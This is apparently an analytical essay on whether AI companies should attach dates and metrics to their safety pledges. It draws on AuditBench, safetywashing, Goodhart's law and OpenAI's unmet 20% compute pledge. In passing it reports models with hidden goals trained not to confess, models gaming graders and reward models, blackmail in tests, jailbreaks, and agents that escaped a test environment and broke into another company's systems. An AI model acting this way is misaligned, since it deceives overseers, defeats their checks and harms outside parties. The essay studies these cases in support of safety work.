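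OpenAI has set a date for automating research, which a critic could argue is at least as open-ended as most safety research. On that view, a developer that won't date its safety research must be reluctant to do so, since the science is no harder to predict.

Defenders can reply that capability researchers have a way to measure progress. Pachocki measured it by how long a task would take a person, and put the models of October 2025 at about five hours. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, OpenAI needed to get from 5 hours to 24 in eleven months, which means doubling roughly every five months. OpenAI didn't say it chose its date this way, but anyone could have used this calculation to check whether the date was reasonable. There is no similar trend line for how well people can supervise systems smarter than themselves.

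Capability researchers also know how to improve the number they track. Pachocki expected progress from better algorithms and from scale, especially from letting models think for longer, where he saw "orders and orders of magnitude to go". Amodei has written that over a decade of evidence now links computing power to general ability. Safety researchers may have no comparable way to make progress. *Anthropic, and Taking “Technical Philosophy” More Seriously*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, raises the possibility that alignment might need 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the last. In that case, extra staff and chips would hardly shorten the work.

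The last difference seems to me the most important one.

Researchers can show that a model has an ability by watching it succeed, but to show that it is safe they have to rule out failures, including kinds nobody has thought of. Amodei made this point about jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards and that people can discover only by trying them.

An intern that finishes seven tasks in ten is useful, but a safeguard that stops seven attacks in ten has only about a 3% chance of stopping all of an attacker's first ten attempts. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To be 95% sure that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 occasions, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and those trials have to resemble the situations the model will face in use.

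These replies fit some of the dated targets much better than others:

| Target | What people can count | What would speed it up | Must it hold in unforeseen cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern, September 2026 | Length of task, success rate, human interventions | More computing power, better algorithms | No |
| Automated researcher, March 2028 | Length of task, but the quality of research is harder to score | The same, if the trend continues | Partly, because people will check less of its work |
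| Superalignment, mid-2027 | Very little, since OpenAI's test was to convince outside researchers | AI systems that do alignment research, if people can trust them | Yes |
| Interpretability, 2027 | The share of planted faults that the tools find | Better methods, AI systems that label features | Partly, since the goal is to find most problems |

Superalignment supports the view that progress in safety research can't honestly be promised on a schedule, because it had no agreed measure and its solution would have had to work on systems that didn't exist. Amodei's interpretability goal is much more like the research intern goal than defenders of that view suggest. He aimed to detect "most" problems, so he didn't promise that the tools would never miss one.

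Capability progress is also harder to measure than it looks. OpenAI acknowledged that it could easily count the code its researchers wrote but had trouble relating that count to research progress, and that success rates were more useful but harder to validate.

Leike told Filan that his team's strategy was to "turn compute into alignment" by building a system that would do more alignment research the more computing power it had. OpenAI made its 20% pledge to support that strategy, and it still says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If so, the March 2028 date should have implications for safety research, which OpenAI could spell out.

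But somebody has to check the results. Leike believed that judging alignment research is easier than doing it, but he also told Wiblin that people aren't very good at judging difficult research without a lot of time, and that some fake research has gone unnoticed for decades. With more chips, a developer could produce more alignment papers without knowing which were right.

The replies give developers good reasons to set later dates for safety than for capabilities, and to give lower odds of meeting them, but they don't justify having no dates. OpenAI presented its capability dates as internal goals that it had decided to share, and Altman told the public that the company might totally fail to meet them. A head of safety could say the same about safety goals. If OpenAI's safety teams also plan with internal dates, it could share those, and if they have none, that would be useful to know.

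One good reason for more caution with safety dates is that governments may rely on them. If OpenAI misses its 2028 goal, it will disappoint investors and perhaps some scientists. But if a government puts off other precautions because it expects reliable lie detection for AI models by 2027, a miss could leave people unprotected. A developer that dates a safety goal should therefore put the odds next to the date, although Leike's 85% would have been easy to misread there.

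### Calendar dates or capability levels

Leike's deadline depended partly on capabilities, because he meant to move it if models improved faster or slower than he expected. A developer could instead set no date and require a safeguard to exist before its models reach a certain level of ability. *The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, comes close to this. Its goal is to have largely solved one part of alignment, the fine-tuning that shapes a model's behaviour, by the time AI systems can automate large parts of research.

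Suppose a developer expects a dangerous capability in 30 months, thinks a safeguard will take 24, and promises the safeguard within 30. If the capability arrives after 18 months, the developer can deliver the safeguard at month 30 and keep its promise, but it will have spent a year with a dangerous model and no safeguard. If it had promised not to use the model without the safeguard, and the research had taken the expected 24 months, it would have had to wait six months to use the model.

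OpenAI has shown how a rule like this can work. On 7 August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities in the company's safety policy, so it required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs used for models of that class fell by 59.2%.

But the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, implying that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power will move to other uses when a company restricts one. A trigger on a single model can therefore protect people from that model without giving safety researchers much more time before the next one.

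OpenAI could also act quickly because it already knew how to build a more secure environment. If a trigger requires a method that nobody has invented, the company can only stop and wait, when delay is most expensive. Leike described this danger to Filan with the example of a company whose model is probably aligned and could earn perhaps a billion dollars a week if released. A few experts are still worried, so the company delays the release by a week, then by another, while the tests remain inconclusive and the commercial pressure grows. He thought the best way to avoid this was to get very good at measuring alignment beforehand, and that work has to start long before the trigger.

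Companies also find it hard to tell when they have reached a threshold. Anthropic admitted that its own thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Competition makes this worse, since a company under pressure will be inclined to read an ambiguous result as a pass. GovAI reports that Anthropic now treats some protections from its earlier policy, including a demanding security standard, as recommendations for the whole industry, because it thinks they make sense only if its rivals adopt them too.

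Some critics wanted developers to stop at once. In July 2023 the entrepreneur Liron Shapira responded to the Superalignment announcement with an opinion piece in The Information arguing that OpenAI should pause instead. Leike addressed this kind of proposal in his interview with Wiblin. He said that OpenAI could stop but its competitors might not, and that if they did, new companies would take their place while chips kept getting cheaper. He didn't want to count on the world solving that problem, so he preferred to make as much progress as he could in the time available.

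Amodei argued that export controls on chips might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems. He didn't expect any slowdown if neither side had a lead.

With a capability trigger, outsiders also can't tell whether the work is on track until the trigger is reached. A developer could promise a reliable test for deception before it hands research over to its models, then neglect the work for two years without breaking its word. So the promise also needs calendar dates. For example, every six months the developer could publish its latest estimates of when its models will reach the threshold and when the test will be ready. If the first date keeps getting closer and the second doesn't, outsiders will see the problem while there is still time to move staff and chips to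 the test.

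## The argument that fixed metrics would be gamed

A developer that says when its test for deception will be ready also has to say what counts as ready. Suppose it promises a lie detector for its models by June 2027 and, so that outsiders can check, specifies that the detector must catch 95% of the lies in a fixed set of 1,000 conversations. The team then has a reason to raise that percentage any way it can. It can tune the detector on conversations very similar to those in the set, throw out the fifty hardest ones as badly written, or build twenty versions and keep the one that scores best. In June the detector reaches 96%, but it may still miss every kind of lie missing from the set. If the company then releases a model it would otherwise have held back, the target has made people less safe.

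This defence of undated pledges would still apply if researchers agreed on what alignment is, because it doesn't depend on the science being young.

### How a measure fails once it becomes a target

Defenders of this argument usually appeal to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. Most people know the law in a later paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related point, now called Campbell's law, that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell's version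 probably came first.

Goodhart described a statistical relationship that breaks down, while Campbell described how people behave. Campbell's version covers more of what could go wrong with a safety pledge, because researchers trying to meet a target may also neglect work that the target doesn't measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from its goal. The simplest is called regressional. If a score is partly quality and partly luck, picking the highest score also selects for luck. If a lab builds twenty lie detectors, and quality and luck vary equally among them, then on average half of the winner's lead over the typical detector will be luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that only an exact measure avoids this. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it is also the easiest failure to correct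 for, because anyone who knows about the luck can discount the score. The lab can also test the winner again on new conversations.

Extremal failures happen when people push a measure beyond the range in which it used to work. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more harmful requests are usually safer. But a developer that pushes the refusal rate towards 100% may end up with a model that refuses any question mentioning chemicals, and people with legitimate questions may move to a less careful product.

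In a causal failure, the measure and the goal rise together for some other reason, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model (a model that scores answers in place of human raters during training) may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. A safety team could make the same mistake with incident reports. Careful labs may file more of them, but ordering each team to file twenty a month will produce more reports without making a lab more careful.

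The fourth type is adversarial, where someone with different aims exploits the measure. In AI safety, this could be the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used models too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, but describes it as entirely plausible that later ones would. Models that cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the grading already do a crude version of this.

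The lab's own staff could also game the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant use the name "cobra effect" for cases where an incentive creates the gaming, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a better-documented case at a company it calls Beta Corp. Employees with low scores on an internal measure faced remedial training and risked their promotions. High scores brought them little except freedom from scrutiny, and their salaries and bonuses depended on sales instead. Workers gamed the measure in secret, and managers told low scorers to get advice from the colleagues who gamed it most.

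Defenders of undated pledges say that fixed metrics would make safety worse, not just fail to improve it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish mathematically between a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, and a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If extreme gaps are common enough (a long-tailed distribution, in statistical terms), heavily optimising the measure can be counterproductive.

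Safety tests probably do contain such gaps. If every conversation with a lie in the set of 1,000 happened to end with the same phrase, a detector that checked only for that phrase would score 100% and catch no lies in real use. The harder the team works to raise the score, the more likely it is to find a shortcut like this, perhaps without noticing.

### Should alignment auditing have a score?

Researchers have argued openly about whether alignment auditing, the search for hidden bad behaviour in a model, should have a target of this kind. Sam Marks, who works on such audits at Anthropic, proposed a score for it in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). He complained that alignment researchers "don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". Researchers who design faster or more accurate systems all know which number they want to raise. They could find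 tricks that raise it without real progress, but in his experience they rarely do.

Marks thought the lack of such a number had made alignment research hard to join and dependent on a few leading figures, who disagree with one another. He proposed that auditing researchers build tools to help an AI agent find the hidden problem in a standard set of test models, with the agent's success rate as the score.

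For example, some researchers develop ways to describe how two versions of a model differ. They now try a method on a few models and see whether the results look right. Marks suggested giving the method to an agent and measuring whether the agent more often discovers that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly malicious.

He attached warnings to the proposal. In August 2025 there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, Anthropic's model with the hidden objective. His team had to use it both to improve its agent and to test it, which he called "a massive no-no". He also worried that researchers would develop methods that work only on planted problems. As a remedy, he suggested testing agents on faults that companies had discovered after releasing a model, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

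The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. He thought great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had settled on a number to improve, they would have lost most of their later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He wanted junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and he didn't mind if they were unsure what to work on, since the field is confusing. His main objection was that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead people astray.

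Marks strongly agreed with that sentence, and said he had criticised other researchers for proposing problems that would pull the field in the wrong direction. He was defending one metric, which he had reached after long thought and several technical advances, and wasn't asking people to invent metrics in general. He also argued that an insight should let its owner solve a problem that others can't. His example was the atomic physicists of 1945, who showed that their insight was real by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

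Marks made the stronger case on auditing, because Ngo never explained what was wrong with the particular score. But Ngo's historical argument applies to the conceptual parts of alignment research, because a lab that set a numerical target for a theory of agency would have to choose the target before it had the theory.

Fabien Roger commented that auditing methods usually either fail almost completely on a given test model or nearly always succeed, so raising a success rate from 50% to 60% matters less than finding one trick that obviously works. He thought most of the value lay in building test models that defeat existing methods. Another commenter said they would hesitate to call a new model aligned after it passed an audit, even if that audit had found the planted problem every time, because a capable system might exploit blind spots that the test shares with its designers.

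Marks wanted a number that researchers could use to choose between tools. Nobody in the exchange was discussing a promise that it would rise, and no one would have lost anything if it didn't. If Anthropic had promised the public an 80% success rate by the end of 2027, its researchers would have had a motive to make the test models easier.

### What AuditBench found

Seven months later Marks and his colleagues released a much larger set of test models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. With the more effective way of training against confession, the models admitted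 to their behaviour only 1–2% of the time when asked.

An AI agent then investigated each model with each of 13 sets of tools, 16 times per combination, more than 11,000 audits in all. After each audit, the agent made up to ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was right.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50%, and they were simple: a second model wrote varied prompts, sent them to the target model and gave the agent all the replies. One target model praised Anthropic's researchers extravagantly and treated everyone else normally. The agent tended to miss this until it had a tool that made the target write sample user messages, in some of which the user introduced themselves as an Anthropic researcher.

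Interpretability tools, on which Amodei had based his 2027 goal, had mixed results and helped mainly with the easier targets. The best tool beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours in one group of models. In that group, the agent with the tool exposed the opposition to AI regulation 88% of the time, while the agent without it never did. But the tool's answers were often too vague to guide an investigation.

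Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which revealed the right evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent used a tool five or ten times and went back to chatting, followed a false lead, or saw the evidence and didn't recognise it. A lab that scored its tools in isolation would have been improving the wrong metric, even if no one cheated.

These findings count against Ngo's view that a score for auditing would mislead people. The score revealed a disappointing result for interpretability, even though some of the people who published it work at a company with a public interpretability goal. His worry would be more justified if someone turned the same score into a promised target. The agent had no list of the 14 behaviours, but the list is now public. An agent that had the list could name any ten of them without investigating and be right 71% of the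 time (10 out of 14), probably more often than the best tools. Models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents were also much easier to audit than the others, so a lab could raise its average by using more of them.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A developer may not need to game a safety target if the number would have risen anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and combined them into one capability score for each model. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated its correlation with each safety benchmark, arranging the numbers so that a higher benchmark score always meant safer behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of models were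 identical.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
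| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By this standard, ETHICS was close to another test of general ability. A company that had promised in 2024 to raise its ETHICS score by a certain date could have kept the promise by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. A promise to reduce sycophancy would have been harder to keep, because more capable models in the sample were more sycophantic.

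They found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, so they recommended that researchers report this correlation for every new one. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation.

The Brier score can be used to check whether one lab's stated probabilities are honest, but it has the same problem when used to compare labs. When Ren and colleagues ranked models by Brier score, the order almost exactly matched the ranking by accuracy. Ranking labs by the Brier scores on their safety goals would similarly favour the lab that had set the easiest goals.

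The models in the study were small and weak by the standards of 2026, and what developers choose to train for can change these correlations. The improvement that Leike reported in January 2026, when Anthropic's models almost stopped blackmailing people in tests, followed training aimed at that behaviour. AuditBench avoids part of the problem because its target models stay the same, so a higher score can't come from better targets, though it could still come from a more capable agent. A lab that promised a higher score would have to say which model the agent runs on, or it could keep its promise by waiting for next year's model.

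### What happened under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said the delay had let its teams get better at drawing out what the models could do, which made the results more reliable. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poorer tests.

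This modestly supports the defenders' argument. A team under time pressure can hand in a weak evaluation on schedule, and a weak evaluation of dangerous abilities errs toward making a model look safer than it is. But the evidence is Anthropic's own account of a three-day delay. Anthropic also responded by lengthening the interval while keeping a deadline, and outsiders know about the delay only because of the policy's rule.

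Karnofsky described more serious effects when he explained version 3.0 in February 2026. The old policy's pause commitment depended on whether Anthropic declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, such as being able to automate much of AI research. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked those abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think this pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable judgment. He also feared that when staff find a safety rule unreasonable, they work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

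Karnofsky gave a possible example of what Campbell warned about. The policy had required strong protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thought this had produced useful work, but worried that it had drawn effort away from the many dull improvements that make a company more secure in general.

Karnofsky saw these pressures from inside the company, and few employees would volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under strain. But he had spent a year pushing for the change he was defending, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. His account of the difficulty has some independent support. Two weeks before the new policy appeared, Anthropic said that deciding whether a model had crossed one of the AI research thresholds required more subjective judgment than it would like.

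However, the thresholds had no dates. They were capability triggers, the kind some people prefer to calendar deadlines. The pressure came from the size of the penalty, a pause in the company's main business. Karnofsky's account is therefore good evidence against attaching a very large penalty to an ambiguous judgment, but weak evidence against promising work by a set date.

### Which promises can people game?

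The argument is strongest against promises of outcomes judged by a numerical test. The number is a proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly, and the company that wants credit for keeping the promise usually chooses and runs the test.

Interim outputs can also be gamed, though outsiders have a better chance of noticing. A lab that promises fifty test cases by March can write fifty easy ones. If it publishes them, other researchers will soon see how easy they are, and the lab will have embarrassed itself without convincing anyone that its models are safe. The danger is greater when the lab keeps the cases private and announces only that it has finished them.

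A reporting date is hard to game because the report either appears that day or it doesn't. The report may be thin or leave out the worst results, but leaving out failures that researchers promised to include is dishonest, and most would find that harder to do than tuning a detector on familiar examples. For the evaluations that ran late in 2024, Anthropic had promised both a date and a certain quality, and the quality was at risk. If it had instead promised to report every three months on whatever tests it had finished, it would have had less reason to rush.

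The risk that a fixed score would be gamed is not a reason to avoid naming any date, though defenders sometimes treat it as one. Manheim agrees that some goals are better left unmeasured, when the harm from a bad incentive outweighs the benefit of a good one. A lab can follow that advice and still promise to explain in ordinary prose, by a fixed day, what it tried and what it learned.

### Private tests, outside graders and milder penalties

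Manheim's remedies for gaming start with secrecy. Students taking a school exam, for example, know the subject but not the questions, so the best they can do is study the subject. He warns that people gradually work out what a secret test contains, and that managers may leak the questions if their own success depends on the results. Secret tests therefore work best when someone writes new ones each time.

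A developer could do this with auditing. If another model like the one with the hidden objective takes 1.5 to 3 person-months, as Marks estimated, ten new ones would take 15 to 30. A large company could do that once a year. On the day of the pledge, an outside group could publish a digital fingerprint of the test (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), then release the test itself after the deadline so the public could check that nobody had changed the questions.

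Exam secrecy keeps the questions from the people taking the test, but a company that keeps its safety targets internal doesn't hide them from its own researchers. They can game the targets as easily as published ones, and nobody outside will notice. Beta Corp.'s score was internal too. Publishing a target does raise the stakes, since a miss becomes a public embarrassment, so an internal target may tempt people slightly less. But publication also lets other researchers point out that an agent could score 71% by guessing.

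Outside graders would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, which critics noticed when OpenAI set its own research intern goal, measured its own progress and declared the goal met. Graders who depend on the company for access or money may still become lenient, and Manheim notes that people can win over a human judge by flattery or by looking busy. It also matters who chooses the graders. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

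A company can also revise a measure that turns out to be flawed. Anthropic replaced some placeholder tasks in its 2024 evaluations with ones it considered better, although its policy arguably required it to amend the text first. That seems sensible, but the same freedom lets a company lower a standard it is about to miss. In May 2025, the month it began applying a stricter level of security called ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the earlier text had already excluded some insiders. Readers couldn't tell from the change alone whether the company had clarified the standard or made it easier to meet.

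Manheim suggests that the only later changes to a measure should be dropping or reweighting parts the organisation named in advance, and that an uninvolved third party should decide on them. A lab could also commit to publishing results on both the old and new tests whenever it replaces one. If the lie detector scored 70% on the original conversations and 96% on the revised set, readers would know to ask why the scores differed.

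Milder penalties would address the pressure Karnofsky felt. Manheim recommends setting a standard to reach instead of a number to maximise, although people may still cheat to avoid falling below it. Karnofsky now prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, because missing one carries a smaller penalty than breaking a promise to pause. But milder penalties also make goals easier to ignore. The kind of penalty matters as well as its size. Beta Corp.'s employees had little to gain from an honest high score and much to fear from an honest low one. A lab that promotes people for reporting a failed detector early would give them less reason to disguise the failure.

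The easiest remedy is to try to game the metric before anyone else does, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. Before publishing the target of 95%, the lab could give a few researchers a week to reach it without building a better detector. If they succeeded, the lab would know that it shouldn't base a promise on the test yet.

None of these remedies makes a numerical outcome safe to promise, and using them all would take time that researchers could spend on safety itself. But researchers without a safety target would still face distorting pressure, because AI companies already have dated capability targets, launch dates and revenue to consider. The argument against metrics assumes otherwise. Manheim describes a school that measures only reading and arithmetic. Teachers there will neglect art, and he thinks even a crude measure of art would help protect it. Safety research without a target is like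 art at that school, which is a reason to measure it too, preferably with a measure the company doesn't score itself.

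## Committing to inputs, interim outputs and reports

Critics of undated pledges can agree that a company shouldn't promise a test score or a breakthrough, because most of them ask for things that the company can simply decide to do. Their reply to the defenders has four steps:

1. A company can honestly promise anything that is up to the company.
2. It is up to the company how much it spends, whether it starts and finishes a defined piece of work, and on what day it publishes.
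3. So it can attach dates to all of these, however unsure it is about making a discovery.
4. So its uncertainty about discoveries doesn't excuse a pledge with no dates in it.

The first premise matches what most of the philosophers say about promising, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Critics sometimes overstate the conclusion. It removes one excuse for avoiding dates, but a company might have other reasons, such as trade secrets or rivals that spend less. It also gives a company that has never asked for credit for its safety research no reason to start making pledges.

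### Who asks for what

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, made the most modest request, which was that Anthropic promise minimum staffing or investment for its new safety goals. They thought this would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable, but they did not propose a figure.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for much more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024. They called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of a lab dividing up its chips, starts from a company that uses 50% of its compute for making models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A third of the 55% that this company uses for research would be about 18% of its total compute.

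In 2026 the requests turned towards law. That summer more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposed rules, including one requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The think tank IFP preferred a conditional policy, in which the government would give companies incentives to move resources out of automated AI research if it crossed a threshold of severe risk. Those resources would go either to spreading existing AI more widely or to making the research safer.

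A promise to spend on safety, like a legal minimum, needs a rule for what counts as safety spending and someone to check it, and OpenAI's 20% pledge had neither.

### What became of OpenAI's 20%

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members when it closed. They said that OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter and that the team's share never came near the promised amount. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor the company answered Kahn's questions.

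The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman, who then returned. One said it had been bad from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it chips. So OpenAI, not the team, decided whether to keep the promise. Its control over the chips also made the promise easy to break, because managers could give them to someone else every three months.

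Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20% either. One source listed three possible readings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and doubled its total every year, it would have 800 at the start of the fourth year.

| Reading | Units for the work in each of the four years | Share of OpenAI's total at the start of year four |
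|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.6% |
| Most of it at the end | 1, 2, 2, 15 | 1.9% |

The first reading would have required OpenAI to give the work four times as much computing as either of the other two. Under the third, a team could get almost nothing for three years and still be on schedule.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four other US senators then asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the pledge and by what steps, and, if not, what percentage it was actually spending (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one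 team. The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman likewise promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

Kwon had a point about the team. The 2023 announcement said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem. But that problem was superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had described as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products like ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, that existing work would count too, so OpenAI might have been able to keep the pledge without buying or reassigning any chips.

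More details came out in April 2026. The blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They put the team's real share of the company's compute at 1–2%. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

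That last remark bears on whether the pledge was honest. *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (AIwire, 2023) reported that Leike posted in July 2023 that 20% of compute was "not a small amount". If the pledge persuaded researchers to stay, they relied on it, and Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics of that kind of reliance in Anthropic's case. If Murati thought in 2023 that the pledge couldn't be met, at least one senior executive didn't believe a promise her company was making, but The New Yorker's account doesn't make clear when she reached that view.

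Most of this evidence comes from anonymous people on one side of a dispute. Still, OpenAI answered it with assurances and no figures. Its best defence is to read the pledge as back-loaded, which would give it until July 2027 to deliver. But hardly anyone who read that OpenAI was "dedicating" a fifth of its compute would have expected the team to get 1% and then be disbanded.

### What counts as safety spending

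Even if OpenAI had delivered the full 20%, outsiders would still have needed to know how the chips were used, because a company can raise its reported safety spending by calling more of its ordinary work safety. Before Superalignment, Leike's team at OpenAI treated training models on human feedback as one of the three pillars of its alignment research. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT this way, so the cost could fairly be counted as either safety spending or ordinary spending.

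Monitoring is another example. In August 2026 OpenAI was adding safety monitoring that increased its compute use by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would take up a sixth of the total (20 units out of 120), and the company would be close to meeting its old pledge without starting a research project. Monitoring today's models is worthwhile, but nobody learns from it how to supervise models that are smarter than their supervisors.

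The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about the work and most of it is a mixture of the two. It suggests making companies publish the code and results of whatever they run on their safety compute. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then bear the whole expense while its competitors shared the benefit. The minimum share of compute set aside for safety would start at about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies wasted all of it, and rise once the scheme seemed to work. Companies could also give the compute to outside safety organisations, so that nobody could take it back in the next quarterly budget.

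This looks like the best answer to relabelling so far, though nobody has tried it at this scale. Its projections still assume some leakage, with a 25% safety share speeding up capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research would.

A company can also keep its input promises and learn nothing. Gan's model shows how much the case for a budget share depends on assuming otherwise. In his main scenario, full-speed development ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, and moving extra compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, cuts that to 51%. But the scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and the model assumes that safety computing builds knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. A critic of budget shares would question that last assumption, and it can fail, as Leike's team at Anthropic found in 2025 when it worked on supervising hard tasks.

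Companies have less control over staffing than over chips. Fortune (2024) reported in August that resignations had reduced the number of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of future, more general AI. John Schulman, one of the company's founders, was among those who left. A developer can promise to pay for 40 research posts, but it can't promise that 40 good people will want them, so it should report how many are empty.

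OpenAI has made an input promise that outsiders can check, though in a neighbouring field. *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* describes its November 2026 commitment of $2 million to an international scientific network that studies AI and children. The sum is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, but the promise has an amount and a recipient who can say whether the money arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports a vaguer pledge, which OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" resources so that it could step in sooner when models misbehave, but the article gives no amount.

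### Test sets, replications and failed methods

Researchers can promise dates for the kinds of interim output they already know how to produce. If they promise a test set, they should specify how many cases it will have and how varied those cases will be. When promising to repeat another group's experiment, they should commit to publishing the result, whether or not it confirms the original.

A commitment to write up a failed method needs different wording, because a lab can't plan for its method to fail. The lab can say, "By 1 October we will publish what we learned from this method, whether or not it worked." Such papers seldom earn researchers much credit, but they save other teams from repeating the work. Under a similar rule, teams in OpenAI's children's research network keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI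 pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

Finishing such work on time is weak evidence that the larger research will succeed. A developer might think it has a 15% chance of building a reliable deception detector by the end of 2028. It would probably finish its test set on schedule whether or not the detector was going to work, so finishing the test set should barely change that estimate.

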